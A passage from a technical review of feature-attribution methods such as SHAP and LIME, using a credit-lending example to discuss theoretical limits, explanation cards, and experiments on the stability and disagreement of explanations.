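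This result covers the worst case, so real models might behave better than those in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that the problem isn't limited to contrived models. One is a calculation for a simple family of models, f(x) = a·xⁿ − x, with a drawn at random from a bell curve. Under a mild condition on the background data, the attribution at x = 1 has the opposite sign to the slope for at least a quarter of these models.

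The other is an experiment on five datasets of tables and three of images. They trained ten neural networks on each dataset and moved single features by up to 10% of their range, to see how the output really changed. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing on almost every dataset, both at telling whether raising a feature would raise the output and at telling which features the output was most sensitive to. LIME and methods based on slopes did much better on some of the tables, though no method did well on images. (Their version of LIME sampled close to the case, unlike the default software.)

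The part about raising a feature is weaker evidence because the test took a large positive attribution as a sign that raising the feature would help. That inference fails even for a linear model. In the made-up scorecard, the applicant's income had an attribution of −60 because it was below average, but each extra $1,000 would still have given her 2 points. The part about sensitivity is fairer because it ignores the attribution's sign, but a feature close to its average still gets a small attribution however strongly the model responds to it.

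Other tools can answer the questions that SHAP can't. A gradient gives the slope of the output in each feature at the applicant's exact position, and Bilodeau and colleagues proved that it always detects whether a sufficiently small change matters. For larger changes, they suggest asking the model directly. Suppose a feature may move by up to δ, the smallest change in output that matters is ε, and the output can't change faster than L per unit of the feature. A test that queries the model at n random values then never raises a false alarm, and it detects a real effect with probability

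1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

For a change of 5% in the feature, a change of 1% in the output and L = 1, five queries give a 92% chance of detection. But the number of queries needed rises steeply when features move together. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that with ten features at the same settings, a chance above 90% takes roughly 20,000 queries. The guarantee also depends on L, which a lender would have to get from the vendor or guess.

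### What an explanation rules out

Bilodeau and colleagues start from a question about one feature. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) ask in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* whether an explanation tells the user anything about how the model treats other people.

Let F be the set of models that the lender considers possible before it sees anything, such as all decision trees. When the vendor reports the applicant's score, the lender can discard every model that would give her a different score, which leaves the set that Günther and colleagues call F_predict. If the vendor adds an explanation, the lender can also discard every model that would have produced a different explanation, and the remaining models form F_explain.

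Now pick n other people at random. Each model in F_predict gives these people some combination of scores. The explanation is informative if there is a positive probability that it eliminates at least one of the combinations. In symbols, for a random sample S,

P( F_explain on S is strictly smaller than F_predict on S ) > 0

This requirement is easy to meet, since eliminating a single combination is enough. Whether common explanations meet it depends on what the lender already knows about the model. The table includes anchors, which are rules such as "income below $60,000 and balance below $5,000". Each anchor comes with its precision, the share of people covered by the rule who get the same decision as the applicant.

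| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | All differentiable functions; all polynomials | Functions whose slope has a limit and can't change abruptly; polynomials of limited degree with limited coefficients |
| Marginal SHAP | Decision trees of any depth; additive models built from such trees | Decision trees of limited depth |
| Anchor with some exceptions | Decision trees of any depth | Decision trees of limited depth |
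| Anchor with no exceptions | | Decision trees of any depth |
| Counterfactual (any case with the other decision) | Decision trees of any depth; continuous functions | Decision trees of limited depth; functions with a limit on their slope, if the vendor also gives the counterfactual's score |
| Counterfactual (nearest such case) | | Decision trees of any depth; continuous functions |

All the negative results arise because a flexible model can match the explanation in one place and do anything elsewhere. A gradient describes the slope at a single point, and a tiny wiggle there can give it any value. Günther and colleagues show that adding invisibly small wiggles even to a linear function makes its gradients uninformative. They class LIME as a gradient variant, but their theorem covers only explanations that can be computed from the gradient itself. Default LIME samples much more widely, so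 the theorem doesn't cover it.

The argument for SHAP is less obvious because SHAP also uses the model's scores for people very different from the applicant. Apart from the overall average, her attributions depend only on the scores of people who share at least one of her exact values, such as an income of precisely $50,000. If features are continuous, nobody in a random sample will share one. A deep enough tree can isolate each sampled person in a tiny box and give them any score, without changing the scores of people who share a value with her. It can then adjust scores elsewhere to restore the average.

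This proof doesn't apply directly to most credit data because the theorem assumes that the data are spread continuously over all features. In credit data, many applicants share a yes-or-no answer or an age in whole years.

Limiting the tree's depth makes the attributions informative again because a tree with a depth of at most K can give at most 2ᴷ different scores. Once the sampled people's scores include all of them, no others remain that could be used to fake the attributions. But a depth of 20 allows about a million different scores, so knowing the limit might not help a lender much. Günther and colleagues describe informativeness as necessary but far from sufficient for a good explanation.

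How much a counterfactual tells you depends largely on whether the vendor guarantees that it has found the nearest case. If $14,000 in the account is just one balance that would have got the loan approved, $14,500 might still lead to a refusal. If it belongs to the nearest approved applicant, the model refuses everyone closer to the original applicant, so the counterfactual gives information about a whole region. The software that firms use searches by rules of thumb and usually can't give this guarantee. Anchors have a similar limit, because a rule with 95% precision allows exceptions, and any finite sample of the cases it covers could consist entirely of them.

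Impossible applicants are a problem here too. Günther and colleagues consider two features that always have equal values in real data and a model that is constant within each cell of a grid. If the average score is already known to be zero, marginal SHAP is uninformative in this case, because the vendor could produce any attributions by changing only the scores of impossible applicants.

The negative results hold for any finite number of explanations, so averaging SHAP values over thousands of applicants doesn't avoid them. This is partly because the definition is strict and counts only what the user can exclude with certainty. By the same standard, a user who saw a thousand ordinary scores from an arbitrarily deep tree would learn nothing about the next person's score, even though a random sample of a thousand scores is a good basis for estimating an average. Günther and colleagues leave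 open what a user could learn with high probability from many explanations. They say that uninformative explanations can still be useful for finding bugs or exploring data, where somebody will check the suggestion anyway.

### Irrelevant inputs with large attributions

A third line of criticism comes from logicians. Huang and Marques-Silva first made the argument in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), and Marques-Silva and Huang give a small example with four yes-or-no inputs in *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023). Suppose a fault detector is connected to three sensors. It raises an alarm if exactly one sensor is on, unless somebody has muted it. Right now it isn't muted, all three sensors are off, and there is no alarm.

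| Input | Would changing it alone raise the alarm? | SHAP value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mute switch (off) | No | 0.172 |
| Each of the three sensors (off) | Yes | −0.120 |

These are exact Shapley values, computed with all sixteen combinations equally common. The mute switch has the largest value, although muting the detector would change nothing.

Marques-Silva and Huang define relevance through sets of features that guarantee the output. A set A is sufficient if fixing its features at their current values v forces the same output κ, whatever the other features do:

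for every x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in A, then κ(x) = κ(v)

They then look for minimal sufficient sets, which stop being sufficient if any feature is removed. A feature is relevant to this output if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set. In the example, the only such set consists of the three sensors. If all three are off, there is no alarm whether or not the detector is muted, so the mute switch is irrelevant.

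They checked every non-constant function of four yes-or-no inputs, 65,534 in all. In 61.7% of them, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for at least one combination of inputs. The figure is about 10% when counting individual cases instead of functions. Cases like the alarm, where an irrelevant feature outranks every other feature, made up less than 0.2%. Most of these functions are arbitrary tables of zeros and ones, so the percentages don't show how often the problem occurs in models trained on data. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) extended the examples to features with more than two values and models with more than two classes.

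The opposite error also occurs, where the only relevant feature gets an attribution of zero. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example small enough to check by hand. Any applicant with a guarantor scores 1. Without a guarantor, existing customers score 1.5 and new customers score −0.5. If all four combinations are equally common, the average score is 0.75. An existing customer with a guarantor scores 1, and having a guarantor is enough to ensure that score.

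| Order | Guarantor adds | Customer adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guarantor first | 0.25 | 0 |
| Customer first | −0.25 | 0.50 |
| Average | 0 | 0.25 |

Létoffé and colleagues blame SHAP's choice of v(S), the expected score when only the features in S are known, rather than Shapley's way of dividing it. They instead set v(S) to 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees the output and to 0 otherwise, much as a coalition of parties either has enough votes to pass a law or doesn't. *The Explanation Game* (2025) traces the idea to Shapley and Shubik's 1954 work on voting power. With this change, each sensor gets one third and the mute switch gets zero, while the guarantor gets 1 and customer status gets zero.

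*Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) argues that the repaired attributions are at least as hard to calculate as the original ones, although simple changes to the SHAP software can achieve some of the desired properties. A lender without the model file can check a guarantee only against the cases it has seen. For numeric scores, someone also has to decide how large a difference counts as a change.

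The new values also leave out the size of each feature's effect. In the scorecard from the beginning, neither the applicant's income nor her balance guarantees a refusal alone, because a large enough value of the other would get her past the cut-off. Together they do guarantee it, so the repaired method gives each of them one half and gives age zero. The zero for age is correct, but the equal values don't show that her income lost her three times as many points as her balance when compared with all applicants.

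*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* points out that Shapley's rule divides a total, so defenders of SHAP can reply that it answers a different question. In the alarm example, the total is the gap between the actual output of 0 and the average of 3/16. Learning that the detector isn't muted raises the expected output from 3/16 to 3/8, so SHAP is correct to report that the switch pushes towards an alarm and that the silent sensors more than cancel this out.

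I think this reply is right about what SHAP calculates, but it doesn't help a user who wants to know which inputs could have changed the decision.

The confusion arises partly from the dummy axiom. The mute switch affects the output in other situations, so the axiom doesn't require its attribution to be zero.

The tenant whose attributions include features from the homeowners' formula is an instance of a theorem by Amoukou and Brunel. Correlated features lead to an impossibility result of their own, but this one holds even if all features are independent and the calculation is exact. Suppose half of all applicants own their homes, and only the homeowners' formula counts savings, at 2 points for every $1,000. A tenant has $20,000 more in savings than the average person. Her savings get an attribution of

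½ × ½ × 2 × 20 = 10 points

One of the halves is the share of homeowners, and the other is the share of orderings in which SHAP adds savings before her status as a tenant. Changing her savings would not affect her score, because her formula does not include them.

Their theorem states that SHAP can credit features that are both "locally" and "globally" irrelevant. They call a feature globally irrelevant if it doesn't help decide which formula applies. The result is weaker than it sounds, because a feature that appears in no formula and plays no part in choosing one still gets zero. They also find that LIME has trouble with such models.

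R-LOCO, a proposed alternative, measures how much worse predictions become when a model has to do without a feature. It then groups people for whom the features matter in similar ways and gives each person their group's average importance for each feature. This requires training new models that each leave out a feature. A lender that has only the vendor's scores could train models to predict those scores, but R-LOCO would then explain the lender's models instead of the vendor's.

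### Additive models and explanation cards

SHAP values have a clear meaning if the model is additive, that is, if it is a sum of separate curves, one for each feature. Bordt and von Luxburg proved in 2023 that the marginal SHAP value is then the height of the feature's curve at the applicant's value, minus the curve's average height:

φⱼ(x) = gⱼ(xⱼ) − E[gⱼ(Xⱼ)]

If incomes of $50,000 and $60,000 have SHAP values of −60 and −40, raising anybody's income from $50,000 to $60,000 adds exactly 20 points, whatever their other features are.

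This does not contradict the result that SHAP is uninformative for additive models built from deep trees, because a single SHAP value gives the height of the curve at only one income. A curve built from a deep tree could jump at the next dollar, so the user also needs to know that the curve is reasonably smooth.

If features interact, one number per feature is not enough. *Explainable AI works but only when we don't need it* (2023) describes n-Shapley values, which extend SHAP with terms for groups of up to n features. In the earlier model with a bonus for existing customers who have a steady income, SHAP gave 0.225 to income and 0.125 to customer status. With a separate term for the pair, income gets 0.20, customer status 0.10 and the pair 0.05, which still add up to 0.35. However, explanations quickly become long, since twenty features form 190 pairs.

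Günther and colleagues propose explanation cards. The provider still gives the ordinary explanation, but also tests whether the reader's likely interpretation of it holds for the specific model and person, and prints the result beside the explanation.

Their SHAP card is for a doctor whose software predicts heart disease. The patient is 43, and his age has a SHAP value of −0.22. On a plot of the SHAP value for age against age for many patients, most people around 43 have values between −0.3 and −0.1, while a 53-year-old has a value of zero. The doctor might conclude that the model would predict a higher risk if this patient were older.

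That can be wrong even if the plot rises steadily. Günther and colleagues show a case where the predicted risk falls when they raise a patient's age and keep everything else fixed. The plot shows only the SHAP value for age, but changing the age can also change the SHAP values of other features. For example, a model might treat chest pain during exercise as more or less serious depending on the patient's age.

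To make the card, the software finds the 50 patients most similar to this one and plots their SHAP values for age. It fits a curve through these points as an estimate of how age affects the prediction. Then it varies the age of each patient in this region and records how the prediction changes. Two dotted lines mark the largest and smallest changes. If the lines are close together, the doctor can read the curve as the approximate effect of age on the prediction for similar patients. If they are far apart, the card shows a warning that the plot doesn't reflect how the model responds to age.

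Two theorems support the card. The first shows that SHAP values become informative if the provider also states a region in which they stay nearly constant, as long as the region contains some of the population and the permitted variation is small enough. Attributions add up to the score, so if they barely change within the region, the score can't change much either. The second theorem shows that if each of d features has a SHAP value whose variance among people with the same value of that feature is at most ε on average, an additive model approximates the real one in the region with a mean squared error of at most d²ε. With ten features and ε = 0.0001, the bound is 0.01, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.1. That would be large for a predicted probability, so the dotted lines are likely to be more useful to the doctor than the bound.

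Günther and colleagues also made a card for a counterfactual, using a decision tree trained on German credit data. The counterfactual's advice to a refused applicant is to increase his savings to 100 Deutschmarks. According to the card, any larger amount would also work, but only as long as he doesn't open a checking account, a condition he couldn't guess from the advice alone.

They have not yet tested whether the cards help people avoid mistakes. The cards also depend on the provider being willing to run the extra checks, although a lender that can query the model freely could draw the dotted lines itself. Trying 20 ages for each of 50 people would take 1,000 scores.

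## Computer experiments: repeatability, agreement and tests with known answers

Proofs about attributions cover every possible model, including contrived ones, while experiments measure how the methods behave on models that people have trained. Most experiments alter one thing, keep the rest fixed and record how much the explanation changes. A lender that uses a purchased model could encounter each of the alterations tested.

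| What changes | What stays the same | How a lender might notice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random choices in the explanation software | Applicant, model, method | The vendor explains the same refusal twice |
| The applicant's data, slightly | Model, method | Her income is $50,100 instead of $50,000 |
| The format of the data | Applicant, model, method | Ages arrive in bands instead of years |
| The type of model | Data, method | The vendor replaces decision trees with a neural network |
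| The trained model | Type of model, method | The vendor retrains its model every quarter |
| The explanation method | Applicant, model | The vendor uses SHAP and an auditor uses LIME |

### Running the same explanation twice

LIME and KernelSHAP both rely on random sampling, so two runs can give different attributions for the same applicant. In 2020, Visani and colleagues proposed two measures of this variation for LIME. One checks whether repeated runs select the same features, and the other checks whether they give those features similar coefficients.

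Recent experiments have found SHAP steadier than LIME. Patel used both to explain a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, which predicts from census records whether a person earns more than $50,000. Between two runs for the same person, the attribution for age, as a share of all the person's attributions, changed about five times as much with LIME as with KernelSHAP. The typical correlation between the two runs' rankings of the twelve features was 0.997 for SHAP and 0.944 for LIME, where 1 means an identical order. The top three features usually stayed the same with both methods.

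Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, took 50 cases from each of four datasets and explained each case 50 times. For each case, they counted how many top-ranked features had clearly separate attributions across all the runs. With a random forest, SHAP did at least as well as LIME in 74% of cases on one dataset, 96% on another and all cases on the remaining two. On those two, SHAP gave practically identical values every time because it sampled so many groups of features. *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions* (2026) also found SHAP more consistent than LIME, whose stability depended heavily on the type of model.

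Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* that SHAP's explanations are less stable when every run draws new background data. They explained each case five times, each time using a new random sample of 100 background people, a sample size common in SHAP's own tutorials. In their example, a neural network refuses a loan. One run gives the amount of credit, existing credit lines and the length of the loan as the top three reasons. Another run, for the same applicant and model, gives savings, the state of the checking account and credit history.

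That example, from the German credit data, is extreme. On that dataset, the most common top feature ranked first in about 96% of runs with the same type of network. On Give Me Some Credit, a dataset with 45,000 borrowers, the most common top feature ranked first in only 70% of runs, and two runs had different top features 43% of the time. The top feature was not reliably more stable for confident predictions than for uncertain ones.

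The attributions themselves changed very little. On the larger dataset, the distance between a borrower's attributions computed with a random background and those computed with the full training data averaged at most 0.01, or one percentage point of predicted probability. The order changed because several features had nearly equal attributions. This matters more to a lender that lists the main reasons in a letter than to one that prints the numbers, because tiny differences decide which reasons are listed.

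A lender could ask for a fixed summary of the background data, such as the averages of a few clusters. Hwang and colleagues found that this made repeated runs agree much better with one another but often moved them away from the full-data result, so runs that agree may share the same error. With a decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, the top three features differed from the full-data result by more than the researchers' benchmark in 89% of comparisons, compared with 6% for random backgrounds.

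Repeating the explanation and reporting the spread of the results is safer but slow. One round of explanations for 9,000 borrowers took about 24 hours on a graphics processor.

### Small changes to the data and its format

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola argued in 2018 that similar people should get similar explanations, and found that common methods often failed this test. This test can reverse the ranking of LIME and SHAP. In *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026), LIME's explanations generally changed less than KernelSHAP's after a small change to the input. For one group of accurate models, the average sensitivity score was 0.18 for LIME and 1.36 for KernelSHAP.

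One possible reason is that LIME's ranges hide small differences between people. A low sensitivity score could then mean that LIME missed a difference that the model responded to. Conti and colleagues report a related objection by Agarwal and colleagues, who point out that the 2018 test assumes the model itself treats similar inputs similarly. If a vendor's score drops sharply when income falls below $50,000, applicants just above and just below that line should get different explanations.

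Patel kept the income model fixed but replaced each person's age with the midpoint of an age band, a kind of change often made before data reach a model. With three bands of equal width, for example, every age under 41 became 29. Patel explained the model's predictions for the same 120 people using three, five and ten bands, first with bands of equal width and then with roughly equal numbers of people in each band.

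To separate the effect of the bands from chance, Patel compared it with the change between two runs on the original ages. In all six versions, the bands typically changed KernelSHAP's attribution for age by more than this, from 2.4 to 59 times as much. They typically changed LIME's by more than this in only two versions. In the other four, someone comparing a single LIME explanation from before the change with one from after it couldn't have told the effect of the bands from random variation.

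The factor of 59 is so large mainly because SHAP's random variation was tiny. In that version, the attribution for age typically changed by about two percentage points of predicted probability, compared with about a tenth of a percentage point with ten bands. The ranking of the features hardly changed, and the top three typically stayed the same in every version. A lender that tells applicants only the main reasons would rarely notice the change, but one that tells them how much their age counted might.

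Ordinary accuracy checks would not have revealed it either. The predicted class changed for at most 5.8% of people, while 45% to 94% had an unusually large change in SHAP's attribution for age but kept the same predicted class.

KernelSHAP's stronger response is not necessarily a fault. Its attributions must add up to the gap between the prediction and the average, so any change in the prediction must appear in them, while LIME can absorb the same change in its surrogate's constant term. Patel also proved that, for KernelSHAP, putting ages into bands is exactly the same as explaining the original model for a person with the new age, compared with background people who also have new ages, so SHAP was correctly explaining a slightly different case.

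### Equally accurate models with different reasons

Many models can be about equally accurate and still work differently, which researchers call model multiplicity or the Rashomon effect. Two vendors could therefore refuse the same applicant for different reasons without either explanation being wrong.

Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, trained five models on each of 24 datasets. Four were tree-based and one was a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability. The study kept only cases that all five models put in the same class, about 68% on average, and compared the models' SHAP rankings in pairs. In 35% of the 93,510 comparisons, the rank correlation was below 0.5.

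The average correlation was 0.68 between two tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and the logistic regression. Another experiment added neural networks.

| Models compared | Average rank correlation | Share below 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two linear models | 0.83 | 7% |
| Two tree-based models | 0.72 | 10% |
| Two neural networks | 0.55 | 34% |
| Linear and tree-based | 0.53 | 40% |
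| Linear and neural | 0.51 | 47% |
| Tree-based and neural | 0.51 | 49% |

The disagreement often affected the features that a refusal letter would mention. In 77% of comparisons, at least one of the top three features differed, although only 8% shared none of the three. On census data, the main features were marital status, family relationship and occupation for XGBoost, which builds decision trees one after another, and education, sex and age for the logistic regression. An auditor looking for sex discrimination might investigate the logistic regression and pass XGBoost, even though both predicted the same class for the people examined.

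Thackshanaramana attributes the gap between model types to interactions. Trees can learn an extra effect when two features occur together, but a logistic regression can represent it only if somebody adds a separate term. Curved relationships would also contribute to the gap, because trees can approximate curves and a plain logistic regression fits straight lines.

The study probably overstates how much depends on the type of model. Two models count as agreeing if they predict the same class, even if one gives a probability of 0.55 and the other 0.95. Their SHAP values then have to add up to different totals, so some disagreement is expected. The study also used TreeSHAP for the trees but KernelSHAP for the logistic regression. A repeat of the comparison with LIME on five datasets found a gap of only 0.08 between the two kinds of pairs, compared with 0.26 in the main study.

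A control experiment was meant to rule out random variation in training. It compared XGBoost models trained with different seeds, the numbers that start a program's random choices, and found perfect agreement on 20 datasets. But the main study used XGBoost's default settings, under which training involves no random choices. If the control used them too, it compared identical models. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) trained 50 XGBoost models with random sampling off and got identical rankings, whereas the rankings varied when sampling was on.

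### Why correlated features change places after retraining

Caraker and colleagues give the example of a credit model that uses income and the debt-to-income ratio. People with higher incomes tend to have lower debt ratios, so a model can get much of the same information from either feature. Over 20 rounds of training, they write, SHAP might rank income first about half the time and the debt ratio first the other half.

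Their theorem is about rankings by global importance. A ranking is faithful to a model if it always puts the feature with the larger importance first. It is stable if it stays the same for every model that the vendor might have trained. It is complete if it puts every pair of features in order, which has nothing to do with the completeness axiom about the sum of attributions. Suppose two equally good models, f and f′, disagree about income and debt:

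φ_income(f) > φ_debt(f)  and  φ_debt(f′) > φ_income(f′)

A complete ranking must put either income or the debt ratio first. Suppose it puts income first. If the ranking is stable, income also comes first for f′, where the debt ratio is more important, so the ranking is not faithful to f′. Putting the debt ratio first would make it unfaithful to f instead. No ranking can therefore be complete, stable and faithful at once.

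The proof, also verified with the proof checker Lean, needs only two models that disagree. Correlation between features explains why such models exist. In XGBoost, each new tree corrects the errors of earlier trees. If the first tree happens to split on income, it captures much of the information that income shares with the debt ratio, so the debt ratio has less to add later. With a different random sample of applicants, the first tree could split on the debt ratio instead, which would reverse the two features' roles.

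In a simplified version of this process, the feature chosen first ends up with 1/(1 − ρ²) times the importance of the other, where ρ is their correlation. At a correlation of 0.9, that is about five times. In simulations, trees that split only once used that feature about twice as often as the others, so the formula exaggerates the effect. Random forests should show less of this effect because they build each tree independently.

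Correlation alone does not make a ranking unstable. The two features also need to have similar importance. If Δ is the average difference in their importance and σ is how much this difference varies from one trained model to the next, the chance that a new model reverses the usual order is approximately

Φ(−Δ/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For two equally important features, this gives 50%. On breast cancer data, 50 XGBoost models came close, with a reversal rate of 48% for two measurements of tumour size that had a correlation of 0.98. But for the 674 most closely matched pairs in six datasets, the formula predicted reversals 40% of the time on average, and the actual rate was 18%.

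The tests on credit data were just as mixed.

| Data | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Simulated loans, with a correlation of 0.99 between income and debt ratio | The two changed places 8% of the time |
| Simulated applications with five correlated types of income | For 43% of 6,602 refused applicants, the main reason depended on which of 25 models the researchers used |
| Credit-card customers in Taiwan | Two monthly bill amounts still changed places 16% of the time after averaging over 25 models |
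| 32,581 real loans from LendingClub | None of the three correlated pairs changed places often enough to count as unstable |

The even split between income and debt ratio is therefore a worst case, and their own simulation of that pair produced a split that was far from even. The simulated refusals are more worrying for a lender because they concern the reasons individual applicants would receive. Salary and bonus swapped places most often, and a lender could avoid that problem by citing "income" in the letter without choosing between them.

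Caraker and colleagues then trained 20 XGBoost models on each of 77 public datasets. They counted a dataset as unstable if at least three of the 20 models ranked the same pair of correlated features in the opposite order from the rest. By this standard, 52 datasets (68%) were unstable. The share was 93% among datasets with at least 20 features and 35% among smaller ones.

They call 68% a conservative figure because 20 models can easily miss an unstable pair. A pair that one model in ten would reverse has only a 32% chance of reaching the threshold. But the opposite error is also likely, because a pair that only one model in twenty would reverse still reaches the threshold 7.5% of the time. A dataset with 20 such pairs would have almost an 80% chance of counting as unstable if the pairs varied independently. The survey is good evidence that most of these datasets have some pair whose order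 is uncertain, but a lender can't learn from it how often the most important feature changes.

Retraining a model and rerunning SHAP can have very different effects on the explanations. With neural networks on the breast cancer data, which has only 569 patients, drawing a new background of 50 people for KernelSHAP made 11% of feature pairs unstable, while retraining made 87% unstable. Hwang and colleagues also found that retraining generally changed the explanations more on small datasets, but rerunning SHAP changed them more on their two large datasets, which had about 45,000 people each.

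### Averaging over models and reporting ties

The remedy that Caraker and colleagues propose gives up completeness. An analyst trains M models, usually 25, and averages each feature's importance over all of them. For every pair of features, the analyst then calculates

Z = |average difference in importance| / (s / √M)

where s is the standard deviation of the difference across the models. If Z is below 1.96, the data do not settle which feature is more important, and the analyst reports a tie. In simulations, averaging over 25 models reduced the rate at which correlated features changed places from between 16% and 19% to between 3% and 4%. Repeating SHAP on resampled data for a single model brought no improvement, because it leaves the differences between models untouched.

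Some pairs need many more models. Reducing the reversal rate to 5% takes about 2.71·σ²/Δ² models, or 120 for the two measurements of tumour size. With 25 models, these measurements still changed places 30% of the time. The reported rate for 50 models is zero, but the researchers had only 50 models in total, so they had no second average of that size to compare with the first.

A lender that buys a model can't apply this remedy, because it lacks the vendor's training data and training code and usually sees only one version of the model. It could train 25 models of its own to imitate the vendor's scores, but the differences between them would show how uncertain the imitations are, not how much the vendor's model would change after retraining. The vendor could apply the remedy itself and tell its customers which features are interchangeable.

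Even then, the average would be the wrong basis for a refusal letter, although Caraker and colleagues recommend it for regulatory reporting, including the reasons for refusing credit. The letter has to give the factors that counted in the decision, and only the deployed model, one of the 25, was used to make it. If that model relied on salary and the other 24 mostly on bonuses, salary is the correct reason. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere that a fixed model trained with a fixed seed has a reproducible ranking, and that averaging discards information about the particular model.

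Ties are more useful when a lender compares versions of a model. Suppose the main reason for refusals moves from income to the debt ratio after an update, while the scores barely change. Retraining alone could have caused the switch, though the lender might suspect a new lending policy. Removing one of the two features would prevent the switch, but it would also change the model and might lose useful information.

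### When LIME and SHAP disagree

Different methods often explain the same prediction differently, which Krishna and colleagues (2022) named the "disagreement problem". According to *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026), they found frequent contradictions between LIME, KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients on four real datasets. Some of their measures count how many top features two explanations share, and stricter ones also require the shared features to have the same rank. Krishna and colleagues also found that practitioners use ad hoc rules to deal with conflicting explanations. *Let's Agree to Disagree* (2024) reviews later work on LIME and SHAP for models used in software engineering, then tests text summaries.

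*GRANITE* (2026) traces such disagreements to how a method fills in absent features and how it credits features that have a joint effect. Either choice can lead to conflicting rankings without any error in the software. In the scorecard with 2 points for every $1,000 of income and 5 points for every $1,000 in the account, a method that reports slopes per dollar ranks the balance first. SHAP ranks the applicant's income first when it compares her with all applicants, because her income lowered her score by 60 points and her balance lowered it by 20. The first ranking is useful if she has a spare $1,000 to put in the account, while the second explains the gap between her score and the average.

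Averaging the two results would mix different quantities and answer neither question. Agreement between methods also doesn't prove that they are right. LIME and KernelSHAP both test the model on combinations of features that may never occur together, so if the model behaves oddly on those combinations, both explanations can be wrong in the same way.

Someone who sees both explanations may pick the more convenient one. The lender should therefore choose the method in advance, as with the comparison group, and require the vendor to use it with the same background data and settings for every applicant.

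### Tests with known answers

None of these comparisons shows whether an explanation is correct. Real data do not come with correct attributions, as Sarpong and Commey point out, so researchers build test cases with known answers. In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) distinguish between the features that determine the outcome in the data and the features that influence the model. If a model has learned the wrong rule, a faithful explanation matches the second set of features and fails a test based on the first.

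*AGOP-IxG* (2026) trains a neural network on artificial data with 20 features and takes the correct attributions from the formula that produced the data. A low score for SHAP may mean that SHAP explained the network badly or that the network didn't learn the formula. The benchmark reduces this ambiguity by testing only cases that the network classified correctly, but a network can classify a case correctly while relying on the wrong features. *XAI-Units* (2025) avoids the problem by using hand-built models whose inner workings are known exactly.

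Human annotations are even less suitable as a test of faithfulness. Saporta and colleagues (2022) compared seven methods that highlight parts of chest X-rays with the judgment of radiologists, and all seven did significantly worse than the radiologists. The highlights may have been inaccurate about what the model relied on, or they may have correctly shown that it relied on the wrong part of the image. A hospital would want to know which, but couldn't tell from the comparison alone.

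Changing the input and watching the output gives an answer that does depend on the model. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extended a benchmark that used artificial pictures of birds, in which researchers could remove a wing or a beak without leaving a hole in the image. They added black-and-white images, tables and time series. The correct importance of a part S is

g = f(x) − f(x without S)

Nine widely used methods showed significant limitations when tested on the benchmark. Part of the mismatch may arise because the benchmark defines the correct answer as the effect of removing one part from an otherwise complete case, which SHAP is not designed to calculate. For example, the applicant from the two-feature model scored 0.8 as an existing customer with a steady income. She would score 0.3 without the steady income and 0.5 without being a customer, so the benchmark's answers would be 0.5 for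 income and 0.3 for customer status. The exact SHAP values, compared with a person who has neither, are 0.40 and 0.20. Unlike the benchmark's answers, they add up to the difference of 0.6 between the two people's scores. A fair test of SHAP's software would compare its output with exact Shapley values. The benchmark is more useful to somebody who wants to know what would happen if one feature disappeared.

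Results can also depend on the type of change. In a test on text, *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) found that SHAP identified the effects of insertions fairly well but was close to guessing for removals.

Other researchers plant a misleading clue in the training data and check whether explanations reveal it. Zhou and colleagues (2022) altered datasets so that an accurate model had to rely on features they had chosen, and found several deficiencies in common explanation methods. Adebayo and colleagues (2022) trained image models to use artefacts such as a blurred background, then tested whether explanations would help someone detect an artefact they didn't already know about. The methods were ineffective, particularly for artefacts that are hard to see, and attributions sometimes wrongly indicated that a model relied on an artefact.

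This test is harder than the one LIME passed on newsgroup messages, where anyone reading the list could see that words such as "Posting" were irrelevant. A lender checking a vendor's model often faces the harder case, because it doesn't know what flaw to look for and the features may have reasonable-sounding names. If the lender already suspects a feature, it can vary that feature directly.

### Features that help a model by cancelling noise

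A model can also use a feature that has no connection with the outcome. Suppose an applicant's bank balance consists of savings and wages that arrived this week, and only savings predict repayment. The model doesn't see savings separately, but it can calculate them by subtraction:

score = 5 · (balance − this week's wages)

Amounts are in thousands of dollars. If this week's wages are unrelated to savings and repayment, they can't predict repayment on their own. But the best model must still include them to remove the irrelevant part of the balance. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable.

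If the average applicant received $1,000 this week and this one received $2,000, marginal SHAP gives her wages an attribution of −5 points. This correctly describes the model, since higher wages lower the score when the balance stays the same. But the lender would be wrong to conclude that people who have just been paid are riskier borrowers. Conditional SHAP doesn't remove the problem, because wages still add information once the balance is known.

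Wilming, Haufe and colleagues (2023) showed that most of the common methods they examined give importance to the suppressor in a simple classification problem of this kind. They consider this a serious limit on what people can conclude from attributions. Their objection is justified if the reader wants to learn what distinguishes good borrowers from bad ones. But if the reader wants an explanation of the score, an attribution of zero for wages would be false, because the model uses them. The value of −5 would therefore count as an error in a benchmark whose answers come from the data, and as correct in one whose answers come from the model.

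### Deleting features to test an explanation

When researchers have no known answer to check an explanation against, they often delete the features with the largest attributions and measure how much the output changes. They reason that a good explanation should identify the features whose removal changes the prediction most. Chen and colleagues ran this test on the LendingClub loans.

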